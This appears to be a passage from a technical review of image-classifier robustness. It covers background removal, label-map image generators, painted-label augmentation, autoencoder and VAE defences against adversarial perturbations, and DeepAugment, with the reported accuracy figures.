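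How much accuracy a classifier loses to the processing, and how much to the change of background class, depends on how it was trained. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. It lost 13.9 points to the processing and only 6.0 to the change of background class. Without the same-class test, a researcher might have attributed the whole 19.9-point drop to the background.

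Retraining recovers most of the accuracy lost on black backgrounds. A classifier trained on the smaller set of photographs scored 63.2% on cut-outs, while one trained on cut-outs scored 84.2%, close to the 86.0% for a classifier trained and tested on photographs. By the earlier formula, retraining recovered 92% of the loss, though the second classifier was trained from scratch instead of fine-tuned. The objects alone thus contain nearly all the information needed to choose between nine broad classes.

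The classifier trained on cut-outs was right on only 54.6% of ordinary photographs. It had also learned to use the size of the object. When Xiao and colleagues blacked out a rectangle around each object, leaving only the background and the size of the hole, it still scored 23.6%, about twice what guessing would achieve. Training on random backgrounds was a better remedy, with accuracies between 71% and 75% on all four kinds of test image, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 12.7 points.

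These figures are weak evidence of how often masks fail in practice, because Xiao and colleagues removed the very bad masks from the test set by hand. Mask errors can also raise accuracy, for example when a strip of water left around a cut-out fish gives the classifier a useful clue.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, avoided most mask errors by using masks from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with high-quality outlines. They tested 35 newer and older classifiers on objects from 918 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Removing the background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. Black, white and noisy backgrounds gave similar results, so the drop does not depend on the background being black, though all three leave a hard edge around the object.

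Classifiers were also tested on the backgrounds alone, with the holes left by the objects filled in. Six representative classifiers named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

Next, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto these backgrounds and sorted the 953,862 resulting pictures by how much the new object's class differed from the old one's. They measured this difference using the final-layer weights of ten trained classifiers, which are similar for similar classes. Average accuracy was 14.5 points lower for the least similar classes than for the most similar. The gap was still 9.9 points after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each cut-out and background.

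Visible seams do not explain this decline. In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, accounting for jumps in colour and brightness at the object's edge changed the estimated loss only from 0.585 to 0.583 points per 100 places in the ranking. However, every pasted object has an edge, even on a suitable background, so this test does not measure how much pasting itself lowers accuracy. Bersch and colleagues express a similar reservation when they compare the pasted pictures with the originals.

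Some of these errors occur even though the classifier has detected the object. ViT-B/16, one of the transformers Bersch and colleagues tested, divides a picture into patches and combines them into one answer. For some pictures it got wrong, many patches indicated the right class, but the final step lost this evidence. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points, although they measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the method.

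Neither project measures the mistakes of a segmentation network. To do so, a researcher could cut the same objects out twice, once with hand-made masks and once with the network's. If $a_0$ is the accuracy on the photographs, $a_h$ on the hand-made cut-outs and $a_n$ on the network's, then

$$a_0-a_n = (a_0-a_h)+(a_h-a_n).$$

The first bracket is the drop in performance from removing the background and adding an edge, and the second is the drop from the network's mask errors. The second could be small on average but large for some images. On a chest X-ray, for example, a segmentation network might leave out a patch of lung that pneumonia has turned white, so the classifier never receives the evidence of disease. Leftover background can also hide such failures in the average, so it would be better to count missing parts of the object and leftover background separately.

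### Photographs made from label maps

A generator can also work in the opposite direction and turn a label map into a street scene. To check the result, Isola, Zhu and colleagues, in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, used the FCN-score. FCN stands for fully convolutional network, an early type of segmentation network. Let $s$ be a label map with $N$ pixels, $G(s)$ the picture generated from it and $f$ a segmentation network trained on real photographs. The simplest version of the score is

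$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(G(s))_i=s_i\big],$$

the share of pixels where the network recovers the class in the original map. Running $f$ on the real photograph that belongs to $s$ gives the baseline.

Isola and colleagues released the pix2pix generator in 2017. A successor, pix2pixHD, followed the same year and makes images of 2048 × 1024 pixels, or 4096 × 2048 with an extra network. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs* (2017) tests both generators with a stronger segmentation network, PSPNet.

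| Images | Segmentation network | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix | FCN | 66% | 17% |
| Photographs | FCN | 80% | 21% |
| pix2pix, high resolution | PSPNet | 78.3% | 39.5% |
| pix2pixHD | PSPNet | 83.8% | 63.9% |
| Photographs | PSPNet | 84.3% | 68.6% |

With the FCN, pix2pix images score 14 points lower than photographs in pixel accuracy and 4 points lower in mIoU. With PSPNet, the gaps are 6 and 29 points. The images in the two tests differ in resolution, but much of the change in mIoU probably comes from the segmentation network. The FCN reaches only 21% mIoU on real photographs, so its gap can't exceed 21 points. A small gap may therefore mean that the generated images are good or that the segmentation network is weak.

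The two measures also differ for pix2pixHD, whose images score only 0.5 points below photographs in pixel accuracy but 4.7 points below in mIoU. Pixel accuracy depends mostly on roads and buildings because they fill most of a street scene, whereas mIoU gives a rare class such as traffic signs the same weight as the road. The remaining errors are therefore probably concentrated in small or uncommon objects, much as autoencoders lose small words first.

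pix2pixHD has three discriminators, which compare the generated image with real ones at full, half and quarter size. Without this arrangement, repeated patterns often appeared in the images. A version with a single discriminator scored 82.9% for pixel accuracy and 57.8% for mIoU, so mIoU was 6.1 points lower. This is some evidence that visible artefacts can mislead a segmentation network, although a single discriminator may have made the objects less accurate too.

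Generated images could get a higher segmentation score than real photographs, although *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs* describes the score on real photographs as the theoretical upper bound. A generator could give every class an exaggerated, typical texture and so make its pictures easier to segment than photographs, which contain shadows, dirt and labelling mistakes. Zero-shot CLIP was likewise more accurate on Stable Diffusion's images than on real ones. A high FCN-score means that one network can recognise the objects, but people still have to judge whether the picture looks real.

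A similar score also does not mean that the network makes the same decisions. PSPNet is wrong on 15.7% of the pixels in photographs and 16.2% of those in pix2pixHD images. If the errors are in almost the same places, its answers may differ on as little as 0.5% of pixels. If the errors never overlap, its answers differ on 31.9%. The flip rate could show how often the answers differ, since each generated image has a real counterpart with the same layout, but the published scores do not include it.

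The label map also limits the picture because it doesn't separate adjacent objects of the same class, so a row of parked cars becomes a single region. pix2pixHD can therefore take a second map that marks the boundaries between individual objects. When people compared car regions made with and without this second map, they preferred the ones made with it 64% of the time.

### Label maps in training data

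A label map gives the correct class for every pixel, so researchers can edit it to get new training images that are already labelled. Hariat, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*, did this to prepare segmentation networks for unusual scenes. They added road signs and cyclists in odd places, or the shapes of bears, deer, cows and rocks, which the street-scene collection Cityscapes does not label. In a third kind of test map, they expanded regions into neighbouring ones.

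Ordinary generators often produced artefacts when given such maps, so Hariat and colleagues designed Robusta, which makes a coarse image and then refines it with a second generator. They report that training on its images makes segmentation networks more robust to disturbances and shifts in the data, and better at detecting unknown objects.

One test of the generators runs an already trained segmentation network on the new images, as in the FCN-score. Failures on unusual scenes are hard to interpret. If the network fails to recognise a road sign floating in the sky, the generator may have drawn the sign badly, or the network may rely on signs being beside roads. The experiments with random backgrounds make the second explanation quite plausible. Pasting a real photograph of a sign into the same place would help to distinguish the two explanations, though it would add an artificial edge.

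Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, used no generator at all. They gave each class in a hand-made label map a random colour and blended the result with the photograph:

$$I_{\mathrm{blended}}=\alpha\,I_{\mathrm{painted}}+(1-\alpha)\,I_{\mathrm{original}}.$$

For each image, they drew $\alpha$ at random, from 0.70 to 0.99 for two of their networks and from 0.50 to 0.99 for the other three. At $\alpha = 0.8$, only a fifth of the photograph's contrast remains. Texture and colour are then poor clues, so the network has to rely more on shape. They altered half of the images in each training step this way, and training took only 2.5% longer.

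With ordinary training, a network based on ResNet-50 had an mIoU of 76.6% on clean photographs and 10.7% on photographs with Gaussian noise. Kamann and colleagues tested five networks on 16 kinds of damage, and training with Painting-by-Numbers gave better results than ordinary training in 74% of the comparisons. The largest gains, of up to 25 points, were on noisy images. They chose the range of $\alpha$ based on results with Gaussian noise, so the gains on that kind of damage are probably somewhat inflated.

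Two variations of the method made the network no more robust to damage. In the first, the painted images contained no trace of the photograph ($\alpha=1$). The network learned to segment both painted images and photographs well, but Kamann and colleagues suspect that it learned two separate skills. The second painted each class in its average natural colour, which presumably left colour as a reliable clue. So to make a network use shape on photographs, the same training image has to contain both the shape and the unreliable texture; adding label maps to the training data is not enough.

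### A direct comparison with autoencoders

No published study appears to have tested a single classifier on both autoencoder copies and segmentation-network images of the same photographs. Results from separate studies cannot show which kind of image harms classification more, because the answer depends on how strongly the autoencoder compresses, and the studies used different photographs and mostly different classifiers. ConvNeXt lost 4.9 points on the best One-D-Piece copies but 33.7 points when the code shrank to 24 bytes. The classifiers of Bersch and colleagues lost 12 to 16 points on cut-outs, which have the background removed.

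The experiment would not be difficult. Photographs from ImageNet-S already have good masks, and a classifier could be shown each one as the original, an autoencoder copy, a cut-out made with the hand-made mask and a cut-out made with a network's mask. With the 12,321 objects in Bersch and colleagues' collection, the standard error of the drop in accuracy would be about 0.3 points if the classifier's answers changed between right and wrong on 13% of the images, as in the hypothetical example at the start.

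If a generator that makes pictures from label maps works on an autoencoder's codes, the same autoencoder's decoder should also reconstruct the original photographs as a further control. Comparing the photographs with their reconstructions would show the effect of the autoencoder, and comparing the reconstructions with the generated pictures would show what the generator changed. People would have to check that the generated pictures still contained the labelled objects.

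Such an experiment could also show whether the two kinds of damage make each other worse. Xiao and colleagues point out that background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. A classifier might recognise a blurred fish because it is in water, and a sharp fish without the water, but fail when both the detail and the water are gone. Let $\Delta_c$ be the drop in accuracy on autoencoder copies, $\Delta_b$ the drop on cut-outs and $\Delta_{cb}$ the drop when the autoencoder copies the cut-outs. If

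$$\Delta_{cb} > \Delta_c+\Delta_b,$$

the background had been making up for some of the detail that the autoencoder removed. Testing autoencoders only on complete photographs would then underestimate the harm they do in systems that also cut out the object.

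## Putting an autoencoder in front of a classifier, or in its training data

Some developers deliberately pass every image through an autoencoder before classifying it, to protect the classifier from adversarial attacks. In such an attack, someone changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern calculated to make the classifier give a wrong answer. If $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $C$ the classifier, the defended system computes

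$$C\big(D(E(x+\delta))\big)$$

instead of $C(x+\delta)$. The code cannot hold everything in the picture, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images has had no reason to preserve $\delta$. If it discards the change completely, the classifier receives $D(E(x))$, the reconstruction of the original. The defended classifier will therefore rarely do better under attack than it does on reconstructions of clean images, and the cost of the defence is the same accuracy drop that paired tests measure.

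### Random noise

Random noise is an easier test than an attack because it isn't designed to fool the classifier. Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of Semantic Completion in Generative Episodic Memory*, ran this test on handwritten digits as part of a model of human memory. Their VQ-VAE encoded each digit as a 7 × 7 grid of indices into a 20-entry codebook, which takes about a thirtieth of the bits of the original. In the journal version, Fayyaz (2022), the strongest noise had a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white. The classifier was 98% accurate on ordinary test digits.

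The classifier recognised more of the noisy digits after a plain autoencoder had reconstructed them, and even more after the VQ-VAE had. The plain autoencoder was the same network without the codebook, so the codebook must have removed some of the noise. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from one of the encoder's output vectors to the nearest and second-nearest codebook entries. Noise that moves the vector by less than $(d_2-d_1)/2$ cannot change which entry is nearest. If this holds for every output vector, the VQ-VAE produces the same reconstruction from the noisy digit as from the clean one.

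Beyond that limit an index can jump to a different entry, and the picture changes abruptly. As the noise increased, the classifier's answer usually switched once, from right to wrong, for digits from the plain autoencoder, but it switched back and forth several times for those from the VQ-VAE. The answer also switched at the same noise level for many test images. Every image in a run had the same noise pattern, so a patch of black background may have turned into part of a digit in all of them.

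A VQ-VAE trained on the digits 0 to 4 cleaned images of 5 to 9 as well as one trained on 5 to 9. A VQ-VAE trained on pictures of clothing was slightly worse at cleaning digits than one trained on digits when the noise was low and, surprisingly, better when it was high. But on noisy pictures of clothing, a VQ-VAE trained on digits did clearly worse than one trained on clothing. Fayyaz suggests that clothes contain strokes like those in digits, whereas digits have no large white areas like those in clothes. If so, the codebook stores pieces of pictures, and the defence can work on a new class made of pieces like those in the training images.

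According to Fayyaz, a VAE could not generalise in this way because it encodes the whole image as a single vector, and an earlier attempt with a VAE had failed. However, *Can VAEs Generate Novel Examples?* (2018) reports that a shallow VAE with a code of 50 numbers produced passable copies of nines, even though its training set contained no nines. Generalisation may therefore depend on the particular network as well as the type of autoencoder.

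### Attacks on the classifier

Luo and Pfister (2018), in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, tested the defence against deliberate attacks. They trained their VAEs only on ordinary images and left the classifiers unchanged. The attacker knew the classifier's weights but did not know about the VAE.

The table shows accuracy under FGSM, the single-step attack also used on the safety classifiers. The size of an attack is the length of the change divided by the length of the image, both treated as vectors of pixel values. It was about 0.01 for the weakest attacks and between 0.17 and 0.26 for the strongest. For the ImageNet photographs, the VAE columns refer to an average of four reconstructions.

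| Images | Originals, no VAE | Weakest attack, no VAE | Weakest attack, VAE | Strongest attack, no VAE | Strongest attack, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 40.8% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 49.6% | 70.9% | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 94.5% | 35.0% | 84.5% | 25.3% | 49.4% |

Luo and Pfister do not list the VAE's results on clean images, but the results under the weakest attacks suggest how much accuracy is lost to reconstruction. On digits, the weakest attack was nearly harmless, so the 98.7% accuracy shows that reconstruction lowered accuracy very little. Under the weakest attack, accuracy with the VAE was 15.7 points below the score on originals for CIFAR-10 and 10 points below for ImageNet. The loss on clean images is probably somewhat smaller, since some of the attack may have survived reconstruction.

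Training a VAE on whole ImageNet photographs, which were 299 by 299 pixels, would have taken too long, so Luo and Pfister trained VAEs on small square patches, reconstructed each patch and reassembled the picture. The edges between patches acted like noise on the classifier. A smoothing filter raised accuracy by roughly 10% on both clean and attacked images, apparently because the mild blur it added harmed accuracy less than the edges did.

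They tried several patch sizes. The VAE for 16 × 16 patches encoded 768 colour values as 512 numbers, and the one for 64 × 64 patches encoded 12,288 values as 1,024. The next table compares these VAEs, applied to non-overlapping patches, with JPEG compression at two quality settings.

| Size of attack | No defence | JPEG, quality 23 | JPEG, quality 10 | VAE, 16 × 16 patches | VAE, 64 × 64 patches |
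|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 35.0% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| 0.023 | 23.5% | 79.2% | 74.3% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.052 | 21.3% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| 0.167 | 25.3% | 40.1% | 54.8% | 47.0% | 56.3% |

For both the VAEs and JPEG, the versions that keep more detail do better against weak attacks, and those that discard more do better against strong ones. With 64 × 64 patches, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points when the attack grew from 0.010 to 0.023, so most of this VAE's 18-point shortfall at the weakest attack is probably due to reconstruction.

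The VAE had little advantage over JPEG on these photographs. Even against the strongest attack, it beat the lower-quality JPEG setting by only 15 photographs out of 1,000. The comparison may also have favored the VAE, because Luo and Pfister trained the VAEs on patches from the same 1,000 photographs. On digits, the VAE did much better than JPEG at quality 23, with 84.5% against 50.5% under the strongest attack.

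In *Adversarial Defense Through High Frequency Loss Variational Autoencoder Decoder and Bayesian Update* (2021), He and Singhal combined a VAE with voting. They added a loss that penalises differences in edges, to keep the reconstructions sharp, and trained twelve classifiers of different designs on the reconstructions. For each new image, the system picks some of the twelve at random and takes a majority vote. It then combines the vote with the original classifier's answer on the reconstruction, using statistics from the training set to weight the two.

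Without an attack, the system was about 91% accurate on CIFAR-10 and about 99% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The Fashion-MNIST figure is surprisingly high, since the classifier Fayyaz used on the same set reached 91%. Neither figure shows how much accuracy a classifier trained on real images loses when it is given reconstructions, because the twelve voters were trained on reconstructions. When attacks targeted only the original classifier, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST stayed above 93%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was on average about 25 percentage points higher than with two earlier defences, Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN.

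### When the attacker knows about the autoencoder

An attacker who knows about the defence can treat the encoder, decoder and classifier as one network and look for a change to the image that persists after reconstruction. Many defences of this kind have failed when researchers tested them against such an attacker. The figures from Luo and Pfister therefore measure protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about the VAE.

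He and Singhal did test an attacker with access to the whole system. Their defence and the two earlier ones all became less accurate, and the average lead of their defence on CIFAR-10 shrank from about 25 points to 5. The attacks were still not as strong as possible, because each targeted the VAE joined to one classifier, while the system took a vote among several. An attack on all twelve at once might have done more damage.

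An attacker can also target the autoencoder itself. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) made small changes to images so that a VAE, or a VAE trained with a discriminator, would reconstruct them as another class. In one experiment, they tried to make the autoencoder turn photographs of other house-number digits into one particular image of a zero. As an example of such an attack, they describe two people who save bandwidth by sending each other codes instead of pictures. The sender encodes what looks like a photograph of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder outputs a request for money.

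Improving the classifier would not stop this attack, because the copy actually shows another class. The attack's success may depend on the method, though. Kos and colleagues had good results when they targeted the decoder's output directly, but another group reported that a similar approach only made the copies blurrier.

A common reply is that randomness makes the system harder to attack. A VAE draws its code at random, so the attacker cannot know which copy the classifier will receive. Luo and Pfister add that a user can change settings, such as the overlap between patches, without retraining. But an attacker can prepare for random variation by looking for a change to the image that fools the classifier on most draws.

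Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, calculated how much protection the random draw can give. Let $\mu(x)$ be the mean of the encoder's distribution for image $x$, $\sigma(x)$ its spread and $\eta$ standard Gaussian noise. They call the VAE $r$-robust to a change $\delta$ if

$$P\big(\|D(\mu(x+\delta)+\sigma(x)\,\eta)-D(\mu(x))\|\le r\big)>\tfrac12 .$$

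In other words, the copy of the changed image is more likely than not to lie within a distance $r$ of the original's usual copy. They prove that, to a first approximation, this holds for every change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\min_i \sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J(x)\|_F}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the copy of the unchanged image lies within $r$. The matrix $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of $\mu$ with respect to the pixels. Its norm $\|J(x)\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares and measures how strongly the code changes when the pixels change. The numerator has the same form as the radius in randomised smoothing, and the denominator converts a distance between codes into a distance between images.

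More randomness helps only up to a point. With a spread of 0.1, $p=0.9$ and $\|J(x)\|_F=0.5$, the guaranteed distance is about 0.26. If doubling the spread makes the copies so variable that $p$ falls to 0.7, the distance shrinks to 0.21. At $p=0.5$ there is no guarantee.

The weight on the divergence term in the VAE's objective has a similar effect. In experiments on small images, Camuto and colleagues found that a larger weight increased the spread, made the encoder less sensitive and helped the VAE resist attacks. Too large a weight ruined the reconstructions. Luo and Pfister reduced this weight to get sharper copies, which should have made their defence less stable. Most modern tokenizers use a very small weight, so the random draw probably protects them very little.

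The theorem is also far from guaranteeing that the classifier's decision is stable. It guarantees only that the copy is more likely than not to stay within the radius, so the copy could fall outside it on nearly half of all draws. Even when the copy stays within the radius, the classifier could change its answer unless a separate proof rules that out.

### Distorted autoencoder outputs as training images

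An autoencoder can also supply training images without being used when the classifier runs. Fine-tuning on compressed images uses the autoencoder's copies as they are. DeepAugment, a method from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), instead randomly changes the autoencoder's weights and internal activations as a photograph passes through it, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs. The output usually still shows the same object, but has unusual distortions that vary from image to image.

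Hendrycks and colleagues used CAE, a compression autoencoder, and EDSR, a network that increases image resolution. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs together with the distorted ones. The table shows accuracy on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and on the renditions of those classes in ImageNet-R. AugMix, in the last row, combines simple operations such as shifting the image and reducing its number of colour levels.

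| Added training images | Photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| From CAE | 92.4% | 41.5% |
| From EDSR | 92.1% | 39.7% |
| From CAE and EDSR | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| From untrained random networks | 92.8% | 42.4% |
| From CAE and EDSR, plus AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |

The distorted autoencoder images raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 5.4 points without lowering it on photographs. But networks with random weights worked slightly better, so the benefit does not depend on what an autoencoder has learned about images. The distortions probably help by making the classifier rely less on texture and more on shape, as Painting-by-Numbers was meant to do.

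DeepAugment also raised accuracy on 1,000 web photographs with real blur, from 41.3% to 45.8% with images from both networks. Adding AugMix raised it to 48.3%. In a separate test with 15 kinds of simulated damage, adding only the CAE images reduced errors for all but JPEG compression, where error relative to AlexNet's rose from 77% to 78%.

Training on the outputs of a damaged autoencoder did not prepare the classifier for JPEG artefacts, which is a reason to doubt that DeepAugment would much improve accuracy on ordinary autoencoder copies. However, JPEG artefacts differ from those of an autoencoder, and none of the test sets consisted of autoencoder copies.

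Hendrycks and colleagues also compared DeepAugment with pretraining on about a billion labelled Instagram pictures, using a larger classifier, ResNeXt-101. On images with simulated damage, its average relative error was 44.5% with DeepAugment and AugMix, and 51.7% with the Instagram pretraining. On ImageNet-R, the pretrained classifier was much more accurate, at 75.8% against 52.1%, possibly because Instagram contains many artistic pictures of the kind that ImageNet's collectors left out.

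Taori and colleagues had concluded that data augmentation does little for natural distribution shifts. The gains on ImageNet-R and on real blur are evidence against that as a general rule, but it did hold when classifiers had to identify types of business from Street View pictures of shop fronts. The training pictures came from the United States, Canada and Mexico. DeepAugment lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 69.5% on new pictures from those countries, and from 43.3% to 40.9% on pictures from France. French shop fronts differ from North American ones in their architecture and design, and distorting the textures of the training pictures could not teach the classifier those differences.
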